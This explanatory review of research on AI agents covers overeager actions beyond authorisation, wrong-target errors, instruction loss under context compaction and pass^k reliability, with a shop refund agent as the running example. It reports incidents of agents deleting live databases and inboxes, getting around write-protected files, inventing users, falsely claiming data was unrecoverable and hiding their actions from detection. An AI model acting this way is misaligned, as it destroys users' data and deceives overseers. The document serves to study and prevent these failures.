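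*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads data from a list of sensitive places, such as stored passwords. Looking at an ordinary file doesn't count, and neither does a plan that the agent never carries out. The definition is difficult to apply mostly because it includes implied authorisation, and people who ask for a folder to be tidied seldom list the files they want to keep. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, separates this failure from malice and from ordinary rule-breaking, since the agent completes a legitimate task but does other things as well.

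An agent can also take the right action on the wrong target, such as refunding the wrong order. The AI Incident Database lists a case from July 2026, in which the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied the user table of his live database after he asked it for sample data for local testing. Cleaning up after a test is normal, but the project's address for the test database pointed to the live one.

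The shop can prevent the first error by taking away the store credit tool. It can't take away the payment tool, so to prevent the second error it has to check which order the agent has chosen.

Both errors can occur without an attacker, when the agent misjudges an honest request. In a prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads.

### Stating the scope

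Qu and colleagues tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) with six language models on 500 benign tasks, in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks like an old backup but holds the only copy of some live passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

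The researchers switched off all requests for confirmation, so the agents' actions took effect without anyone approving them. A program then checked the files and the action log for anything the agent should not have done.

To measure the effect of wording, they also wrote 76 tasks in two versions. One contained a block of text called "Scope of consent", which set out what the agent had permission to do. The other left out this block and was otherwise identical. The table shows how often Claude Code took an out-of-scope action with three different models:

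| Model inside Claude Code | With the block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, attributes the rise from 0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 runs) to the removal of one sentence that required the user's consent. But the whole block was missing, not just that sentence, and the model was GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model.

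The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 tasks, which also varied the style of the request, the files in the folder and other features. There, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of tasks with no information about scope and 11.8% of those that explicitly ruled something out. With fewer than 170 tasks in each group, chance could easily produce that difference. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 paired tasks by hand and regard the effect in those tasks as an upper bound, for tasks especially sensitive to such wording.

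The paper presents the result mainly as a problem for testing, because an agent that respects limits only when the prompt spells them out hasn't inferred them from the task. The result is rather good news for people who write procedures, since a few lines about what the agent may touch take almost no effort to write and may help a good deal.

How often a model overstepped depended more on the product running it than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask whether to continue. Across the models, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and from 5.4% to 27.7% in the other three products. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), so stopping to ask apparently did little to lower the completion rate.

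All these rates are probably somewhat too high. When people re-examined 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the program's 25 flags and found no cases it had missed. The six false alarms all came from one type of task.

### Guessing the target

A statement of scope doesn't help much if the agent can't tell which object the user means. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this with 69 routine jobs in the running of software, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each request, for a total of 2,208. The versions differed in three ways:

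- how clearly they stated the action
- how precisely they identified the target, from its full name to something like "the old one"
- whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared live system.

The environment and the correct action stayed the same, and a program compared the system before and after each run. The agents again worked without confirmation.

According to the paper's abstract, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, by acting on the wrong target, doing more than the job required, or both. Agents often did nothing, so the share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3%. The ranges come from five combinations of coding agent and model, using the models Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4.

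Agents' accuracy depended most on how precisely the request described the target. When the request named the target in full, agents did the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest description, that share fell to 8.6%, and the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

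The 8.6% is less bad than it sounds, because when several objects match "the old one", only the grader knows which one the user meant, and even a sensible guess will often be wrong. The agents' mistake was guessing at all when they could have asked the user.

How often the models asked clarifying questions depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of all runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that an explicit tool for asking the user explains this gap, though they didn't test its effect separately. Such a tool would be easy to add.

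### From coding to business workflows

Neither study tested refunds, hiring or any other office procedure, and their rates won't apply to that kind of work. A coding agent usually has a command line, which can do almost anything on a computer, while a refund agent may have only six tools. Both research groups also designed their tasks to give agents opportunities to exceed their authorisation. Ji and colleagues describe their figures as a stress test of agents that work without confirmation, not as a forecast of incidents where people check the agents' actions.

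However, the conditions behind the errors do occur in offices. A request to "refund her last order" is ambiguous if the customer placed two orders that morning. Shared settings are probably another source of errors. In Ji and colleagues' test, agents went beyond the required scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the job concerned separate objects, such as a file or a ticket, and in 60% to 77% when it concerned shared controls of a live system, such as traffic routing. The closest equivalent in a shop is paying one refund versus editing the refund rules for everyone.

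Newer models still overstep when they meet an obstacle. Lim and Neo (2026, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*) took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one in the role of the user. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations. Average overreach was only about 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and roughly seven in ten runs received the lowest score.

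The rates behind these averages varied widely by situation. When a colleague's login would have let the agent finish, the models used it in 1% to 6% of runs, although in some runs the agent never came across the login. When the agent needed to change a write-protected file, it tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs.

An agent might reasonably mistake a locked file for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against changing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped trying to change them, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 runs, which is a serious risk.

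### Incidents in real use

In July 2025, the Replit agent deleted live records during a code freeze. The AI Incident Database, which has five reports on the case, lists it as one of unauthorised destructive commands. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds details from Fortune magazine. Jason Lemkin had worked with the agent for eight days and had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records, made up 4,000 users and falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the lost data.

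Huang says the agent invented the users to cover the damage, but a second-hand account can't establish that. The false answer about recovery was dangerous whatever caused it, because a less persistent customer might have given up on data that still existed.

PocketOS, a maker of vehicle rental software, had a similar loss in April 2026. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live database and all its backups, and the service was down for 30 hours. Ji and colleagues report that the task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. The agent could also reach the backups, so a single mistake destroyed them along with the live database.

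METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects more deliberate cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention:

- 18 come from METR's own tests. It chose these as the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.
- 24 come from public documents. METR included every incident it found with enough detail.
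- 2 come from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR left out any test meant to provoke misbehaviour. Because of these criteria, the list can't show how often agents misbehave or whose agents are worst. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post, so the Replit and PocketOS cases aren't among them. Anthropic's share may be large only because it publishes more. The list also isn't a running total of known incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, still gives the count as 44.

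METR's cases are more useful as evidence of how agents behave once they overstep. In 25 of the 44, the agent also tried to avoid detection or hide what it had done. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. A shop should therefore check the record of tool calls rather than rely on the agent's closing message.

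### Limits outside the conversation

A shop can also restrict what an agent is able to do, whatever the model decides. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access that its job requires. For the refund agent, the limits might look like this:

```
tools:       look_up_order, check_fraud_flag, ask_manager,
             pay_refund, notify_customer, log_case
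orders:      read only
payments:    original payment method, up to the order total
other data:  no access
```

The first entry is an allow-list. The harness rejects any call to a tool that isn't on it, so the agent can't issue store credit. With read-only access to orders, the agent can look up an amount but can't change it. The payment limit belongs in the agent's credential, the key it uses to identify itself to the payment system. That system will then refuse a transfer to a different card even if the agent finds another way to send the request. An allow-list protects much less if one of the listed tools is a command line, because the agent can use it to do the work of many unlisted tools.

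An agent that runs under an employee's account gets all of that employee's access. Playtech, citing a report by the technology site The New Stack, says that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, responded to an ordinary fault by deleting and rebuilding a whole environment. Kiro had inherited an engineer's broad access, which let it bypass a process that required two people. Huang puts the outage at 13 hours. If Kiro had had its own account, with permission only to propose changes, an engineer would have had to carry out the rebuild.

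GitHub Agentic Workflows limit what the agent can do through the header, which gives it read-only access and lists the outputs it may produce. The agent runs in a container isolated from the rest of the machine. Even when the header allows comments, the agent can't post them directly. It has to submit each one as what GitHub calls a safe output, which the system validates before posting. The compiler also checks the header and adds security settings before the workflow can run. A team can restrict the workflow to its own members.

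There is little direct evidence on how such barriers compare with written rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested coding agents with a 278-word rules file and with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests to a simulated service. With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked all five. With no gate and a neutral text in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

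The numbers are too small to show whether the file changed what the agents tried to do. Because of an error in the test script, Dhuri also never tested the rules file without the gate in front of the service. The file unexpectedly lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because the agent followed a rule that conflicted with the tasks. A rule that restricts only access is less likely to interfere with the work.

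### What permissions miss

Permissions usually don't depend on what has happened earlier in a run. The refund agent needs the payment tool, so the limits above would also let it pay before the fraud check. Playtech describes a real example from a report that Anthropic published on 9 October. In a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had permission to use a form and was supposed to fill it in and stop before sending it. It sent the form, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. To prevent early payments, the shop would need code that tracks the steps and withholds the payment tool until the fraud check is complete.

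A permitted action on the wrong target can also get past permission checks. An agent allowed to refund any order can refund the wrong one, and the payment system will accept the refund. The shop could issue a credential for a single order and cancel it when the case closes, but a person or program would still have to pick the right order first. Narrow credentials work better when the boundary is fixed in advance. An account with access only to test data would probably have saved Lemos's user table, because the live database would have rejected that account whatever address was in the settings.

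Limits on single actions, like approvals of them, don't cover the actions' combined effect. For example, the refund agent could pay the same customer $450 on each of ten orders without reaching the $500 threshold. A daily cap for each customer would catch this, but only if someone had thought to set one.

Agents may try to get around a limit, as the agents in Lim and Neo's test usually did with a locked file. If the payment tool refuses a refund, the agent may try store credit, a discount code or a replacement order, so the shop has to restrict every tool that can give a customer something of value. It should also word the refusal so that the agent doesn't mistake it for a fault. An agent that sees "Error 403" may look for another way, whereas "Refused by policy: ask a manager" gives it a permitted next step.

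## Long sessions: lost instructions and lost details

When the payment tool rejects a refund, the agent sees the rejection as it tries to pay, but it has to keep following a written procedure for the whole session. Suppose the shop's agent handles a day's refunds in one session. The six steps take up fewer than 100 tokens, and by the sixtieth order the context window may also hold 100,000 tokens of order records, messages and tool results.

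Researchers use the word drift for a growing departure from the instructions as a session gets longer. It can come about in at least four ways:

- **Dilution:** the procedure is still in the context, but it has less influence on what the model does. The agent stops logging cases.
- **Confusion:** the agent mixes up details that it read earlier, and pays one customer the amount from another's order.
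- **Self-conditioning:** the agent's own mistakes are in its history and make further mistakes more likely. It skipped one fraud check, so it skips the next.
- **Compaction loss:** the harness replaces the history with a summary, and the summary leaves out the approval rule.

All four problems can lead to the same wrong payment, but they need different remedies. Controlled experiments have demonstrated self-conditioning and compaction loss. They have also shown that length alone can lower accuracy, though much less in large models than in small ones. The evidence that agents confuse details in long workflows is the weakest.

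### Length and the agent's own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) examines why models fail at long tasks even when each step is easy for them. Each model was given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

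All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had less than an even chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If each step succeeds with a constant probability *p* and errors are independent, the number of steps that a model completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

With 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69, and with 99.9% it is about 693. Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer procedures. Qwen3-32B fell far short of 69, partly because it, like the other models, made more mistakes per turn as the task went on.

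To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more wrong answers, an effect called self-conditioning.

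Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but size didn't prevent self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their earlier reasoning isn't in their context and they work out each turn afresh.

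Most current agents reason before they act, so this experiment probably overstates the problem for them, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) suggests the problem persists. In 16-step simulations, most of the newer models kept to their assigned goal when they worked from the beginning. Most drifted when they took over a run that already contained a switch of goals, and only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning kept fully to the assigned goal. Most models drifted more in 32-step simulations. For the shop, the risk is greatest when an agent resumes a case that a colleague or another agent left half-finished.

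In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave models the same tasks either as one complete instruction or piece by piece through a simulated user. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 90% with complete instructions and 65% with piecemeal ones. (The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, apparently calculated differently.) The models' best attempts were only slightly worse with piecemeal instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much larger.

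Scores fell even in conversations of two turns, so length can't explain this result. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a solution too early and then stick to it. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on a lamp and mention only later that she bought two and returned one. An agent that has already settled on a refund amount could fail to update it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the models become less capable. They attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report that their method for addressing this gap greatly reduces the drop. The disagreement matters less for a written workflow, because the procedure is complete from the start and only the facts of the case arrive in pieces.

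### When the procedure is still in the context

A common explanation for dilution is attention decay. A model weighs the parts of its context, and the instructions may count for less as other text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. Attention decay was a hypothesis in that earlier work, and the experiments didn't establish it as the cause.

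More recent studies show that agents often follow a rule less as a session continues, though the decline isn't steady. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tracked one instruction while coding agents wrote function after function. Each additional function was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of compliance. At that average rate, an agent that complied 90% of the time would comply about 83% of the time ten functions later and 74% after twenty. Actual compliance rose and fell, and also seemed to depend on the content of the work. In runs where the agent failed to follow the instruction early on, it still complied 55% of the time afterwards, so it hadn't simply lost the rule.

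The kind of work can matter more than the length of the session. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions between a care assistant and its users. In sessions about physical wellness, the share of the assistant's turns that departed from its role or task rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In sessions about users' social lives or their past, that share never exceeded 11%. The study was observational, and what caused these departures may have differed by topic.

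Rules also seem to hold up better when compliance can be counted. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that guided people's reflection in a randomised trial. With the stricter of two prompts, 72% of its replies stayed within a two-sentence limit, and it used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. But it praised participants in about half its turns despite being told not to, and it drifted more from its instructions as sessions went on. A shop can expect an agent to keep following "log the case" for longer than "don't encourage customers to ask for more".

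Some evidence also counts against gradual decay. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far models departed from an assigned persona in long coding sessions. The departure was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards. Keeping a persona differs from following a procedure, but the result shows that a fault observed late in a session may have been present almost from the start. Showing that session length contributed to the fault requires a comparison with earlier turns.

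Most of the evidence on confusion of details comes from reading tasks. *Slipstream* (2026) describes context rot, a fall in accuracy as the context grows even though all the relevant information is still there, and cites reported losses of 13.9% to 85%. In HANDBOOK.md, Panavas and colleagues list lost rule details among the recurring failures, but they didn't vary task length. None of these studies gave an agent dozens of similar records and counted how often it used the wrong one, which would be the most useful test for a shop.

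### What compaction removes

A diluted rule can still influence the model, but compaction can remove it altogether. The harness usually has a model summarize the history when it nears a set limit. Whatever the summary omits does not reach the model in later steps, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains. Some systems compact at fixed intervals instead, which often interrupts an unfinished subtask, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). The refund agent might then lose track of an approval request that the manager hasn't answered.

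The best-known case involves OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told it to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. Business Insider quoted her as saying, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini". Compaction had reportedly removed her instruction. Both the events and the explanation come from Yue's own account.

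Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. The harness compacted the session at 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

| | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
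|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the rule (37%). The first two rows of the table don't perfectly isolate the effect of compaction, because the user said "continue" only after compaction. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison, because both used the same summaries and mailboxes. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the message, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would.

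The researchers then tested 15 rules in 50 long histories from each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. The summaries kept 17% of the rules on average across the compaction methods, but a method that kept only the five latest turns kept none. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst.

When the rule stayed the same, summaries of longer histories were clearly less likely to keep it. In the tool-use histories, summaries kept about 90% of rules when they covered 10,000 tokens, and far fewer at 100,000. The summaries were about equally long in both cases, so they had less room for each sentence of the longer history. The researchers built the chat and tool-use histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, so a rule from the beginning may look less relevant than it would in one continuous job.

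### Rules disappear while scores stay the same

More capable models keep more rules, but they still lose some. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on long programming and research tasks. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet, or deriving its version from the original. These three rules appeared once, in the first message.

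The prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average. The tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary was based on the previous one, so a rule that one summary dropped had little chance of coming back. The models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three |
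|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

These differences may also exaggerate the rise over time. Models whose histories grow quickly go through more compactions, so they may account for more of the late summaries.

Salle and colleagues also varied the point at which compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, while keeping the tasks the same. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. An agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, so it can finish the job without remembering the instructions for how to do it. Lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated in this benchmark, because the cheating began before the first compaction. A missing rule raises the risk of a violation, but the agent may still behave correctly without it.

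In real sessions, summaries also preserve the goal better than the method. In 44 coding sessions with users, the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. It lost 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that rules about the process survived least often. This is a problem for prose workflows, which consist largely of such rules.

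Whether a procedure survives compaction therefore depends on where it is in the context. In the harness that Salle and colleagues used, the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, returns in full after each compaction. A rule in a user's message survives only if the summary includes it. The same should be true of a skill, because its text enters the context as a tool result. The agent could load the skill again only if something in the summary prompts it to.

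### Measuring what has to survive

Xu and colleagues try to identify vulnerable workflows before anyone runs them. Their compiler, ARTIC, turns a prose workflow into separate steps, each with a list of the results, or artifacts, that it reads and writes. An artifact is live at a given point if a later step needs it. The compaction pressure at that point is the total size of the live artifacts, and a workflow's score is its highest compaction pressure.

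Suppose a refund needs approval. The order record takes 400 tokens, the fraud result 20, the approval 80 and the payment receipt 100. The final log entry uses all of these except the fraud result.

| If compaction happens after | Results still needed | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | Order record | 400 |
| Checking for a fraud flag | Order record, fraud result | 420 |
| Getting approval | Order record, approval | 480 |
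| Paying the refund | Order record, approval, receipt | 580 |
| Notifying the customer | Order record, approval, receipt | 580 |

The agent doesn't need to retain the fraud result after the approval step because no later step uses it. The score for this workflow is 580. If the agent processed 20 such orders and logged them all at the end, it would have to retain 20 sets of results, and the score would be 11,600. Logging each order as it closes avoids this increase.

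The measure is useful for planning, but it is based on the size of results and doesn't estimate how likely a summary is to omit them. It also doesn't cover standing rules. "Don't pay before the manager agrees" is only a few tokens long, and the compaction tests show that summaries often drop such instructions. ARTIC handles these rules separately by giving each step its own instructions.

Xu and colleagues tested this design on the patient-referral workflow. They selected cases that both the prose and compiled versions had solved, then reran them with failed model requests or with forced compaction at 10,000 or 20,000 tokens. Under the strongest disturbances, the prose version solved 80% of these cases and the compiled version solved all of them.

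The comparison favours the compiled version, but the test was small. The workflow had only 25 cases, and the prose version had solved no more than 60% of them with any of the six models. Some of the drop may be ordinary variation, since an agent can fail a case it solved before. Compaction at 10,000 tokens is also much earlier than in most products. The result shows that prose execution can fail under conditions that the compiled version handles, but the 80% figure isn't an estimate for normal use.

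### Why time horizons measure something else

METR's 50% time horizon for a model is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. These horizons have grown quickly, but they measure whether the agent completes a task, not whether it follows a prescribed procedure.

Both final-state grading and tests of completion pass an agent that skips the fraud check on an unflagged order, and skipping steps may even help an agent finish longer jobs. Panavas and colleagues make this criticism of agent benchmarks in general, which they say rarely test whether a binding document restricts what the agent does. In Salle and colleagues' results, scores stayed level while the rules disappeared, which shows how far completion and compliance can diverge.

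The units don't fit this work either, because a day's refunds may take a person eight hours but consist of many short cases that follow the same few rules. A shop also needs far better than a 50% chance that the agent will seek approval when it should.

Sinha and colleagues measured a different kind of horizon, somewhat closer to fidelity because the model had to carry out a plan the researchers supplied. They measured the largest number of additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These 2025 results show that a model can follow a very long plan when every step is alike, but the dictionary task included no approval steps or requests to skip a step.

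### What helps

**Restating the rule** after compaction takes little effort, and it cut the number of inbox sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining risk is still serious for irreversible actions, and this only works if someone knows that compaction has happened. Repeating a rule before compaction also makes it more likely to survive, but the benefit levels off. In one test, labelling rules "important constraint" raised the share that survived from 24.4% to only 38.3%.

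**Checklists** are harder to assess because none of these studies tested one. In the closest experiment, Sinha and colleagues prompted models to verify their answers at each turn, which didn't fully remove self-conditioning. A checklist could still help with omitted steps, but if it exists only in the conversation, the next summary may drop it too.

**State files** store information outside the context window. Salle and colleagues had the harness save the complete history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. The agent could in principle recover everything, but its scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. To use the file, the agent had to decide to open it and then find the relevant part. The researchers compared task scores, so the test doesn't show whether the file helped agents obey the rules.

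Wang, Zhang and colleagues had much better results with a short list of standing rules. A small model read each user message and copied any such rules into the list, which the harness automatically attached to every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the rules. When the researchers asked a model to choose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it, the share of correct choices rose from about 54% (guessing would give 50%) to between 93% and 96%.

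The published version reads only what users write, so it would miss the refund procedure if the agent loaded it as a skill. A shop could fix this by having the harness attach the skill file after each compaction, which would also avoid relying on a second model to recognise the rules.

**Earlier compaction** may not help the shop keep more rules. Summaries of shorter histories each keep more rules, but the session needs more summaries. If each summary of 10,000 tokens keeps a rule with 90% probability, and the losses are independent, the rule survives ten summaries with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the same setting, the best open-weight method kept 36.3% of rules with a single summary of 100,000 tokens.

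**Fresh sub-agents** avoid much of the problem by starting with an almost empty context. Salle and colleagues leave a direct comparison with compaction to future work, but other results offer some indirect support. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason before answering. ARTIC gives its steps to separate agents, and each read 63% fewer tokens on average than an agent working from the full text. This may be one reason forced compaction did so little harm to the compiled workflow.

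A sub-agent has only the information it is given, so a poor handover can lose a detail just as a poor summary can. The refund procedure is easy to divide because most orders are unrelated. The shop can start a new session for every order, with the full procedure at the top, and no session will come near the limit of the context window. But an agent that is given only one order can't check whether the customer has reached a daily cap on refunds, so the shop would have to keep a count of each customer's refunds that day in its database and include it in each new session.

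## Repeated runs and different models

If the shop starts a new session for every order, its agent carries out the same procedure from scratch thousands of times a year. The shop can use an average success rate to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to predict which orders will go wrong or whether the agent would treat the same order the same way tomorrow.

Suppose two agents each get 80% of refunds right. The first fails on every flagged order, a fifth of the total, and gets the rest right. The second fails on a random fifth of all orders. The shop can send flagged orders to a person and let the first agent do the rest, but it can't predict which orders the second agent will get wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also raise a problem of fairness. If an agent approves one customer's refund and denies another's in identical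 circumstances, the company may face legal claims as well as complaints.

Runs differ partly because a model normally chooses each token with some randomness. Operators can turn this off in many models by setting a value called temperature to zero, but some variation remains because of tiny rounding differences, which depend on factors like how busy the server is.

### Counting repeated successes

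The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same case all succeed, averaged over cases. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a counterpart to the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out a successful attempt, but not tasks like paying a refund, which a shop can't repeat in order to keep the best attempt.

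To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each case n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that case is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Here is an example with ten runs per case and k = 3:

| Refund | Successes in 10 runs | pass^1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
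| $40, no flag | 10 | 100% | 120/120 = 100% |
| $620, no flag | 7 | 70% | 35/120 = 29% |
| $40, flagged | 2 | 20% | 0/120 = 0% |
| Average | | 63% | 43% |

Cubing the 70% would give 34%, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its cube. The estimate above avoids this bias but still has sampling error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives exact formulas for that error.

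Pass^k is the probability that k repeats of the same case all succeed. A day's orders are all different, so pass^k does not give the probability that they all succeed. If each of three orders is equally likely to be any of the kinds in the table, all three succeed with probability 0.63³, or about 25%, well below the 43% for pass^3.

### τ-bench since 2024

In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It has tools and a written policy, and a language model plays the customer. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the correct final state and give the customer the necessary information. The simulated customer's wording changes from run to run, so pass^k also reflects how well the agent handles that variation. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an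 agent can pass even if it processes a return without the confirmation that the policy requires.

Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work that found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and they use only the other 26. Princeton University removed one agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples in the agent's prompt included test tasks.

Victor Barres, one of the developers, dates the successors to June 2025 (τ²-bench) and March 2026 (τ³-bench). Sierra, the company behind the benchmarks, corrected many of the older tasks in the 2026 release and reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, a self-reported score.

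The 2026 release also added a harder set of banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a knowledge base. According to Sierra, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3% in March 2026. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%, according to ZenML's summary of Sierra's results. Artificial Analysis now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first, with 51.3%.

### The same referral ten times

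Xu and colleagues used pass^k to compare their patient-referral workflow in prose with a version compiled by ARTIC, in which code decides which step comes next. They ran each of the 25 cases ten times with each version, using a model they don't name:

| | pass^1 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | about 51% | 16% |
| Compiled | about 88% | 72% |

With ten runs per case, pass^10 is the share of cases that passed every run, which was 4 of 25 for prose and 18 of 25 for the compiled version. The sample is small, but the difference is too large for chance to explain easily. The results are compatible with true rates of roughly 5% to 36% for prose and 51% to 88% for the compiled version.

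If every case had the same 51% chance of success in every run, and the runs were independent, a case would pass all ten with probability 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and we would expect none of the 25 prose cases to do so. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that repeated runs often aren't fully independent, but the dependence would have to be very strong for four cases to pass all ten. The cases must therefore differ a good deal in their chance of success, and some of them pass nearly every time.

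The other 21 cases passed about 42% of their runs on average. It is more likely that some of them fail nearly every time while others usually pass than that all of them are unpredictable, because in a separate test with six models, at least five of the 25 cases failed with every model.

When a shop tests its agent before release, one or two runs will expose a case that nearly always fails, and the shop can then rewrite the procedure or send such orders to a person. A case that succeeds 80% of the time is much easier to miss, because it will pass three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) and ten in a row about 11% of the time.

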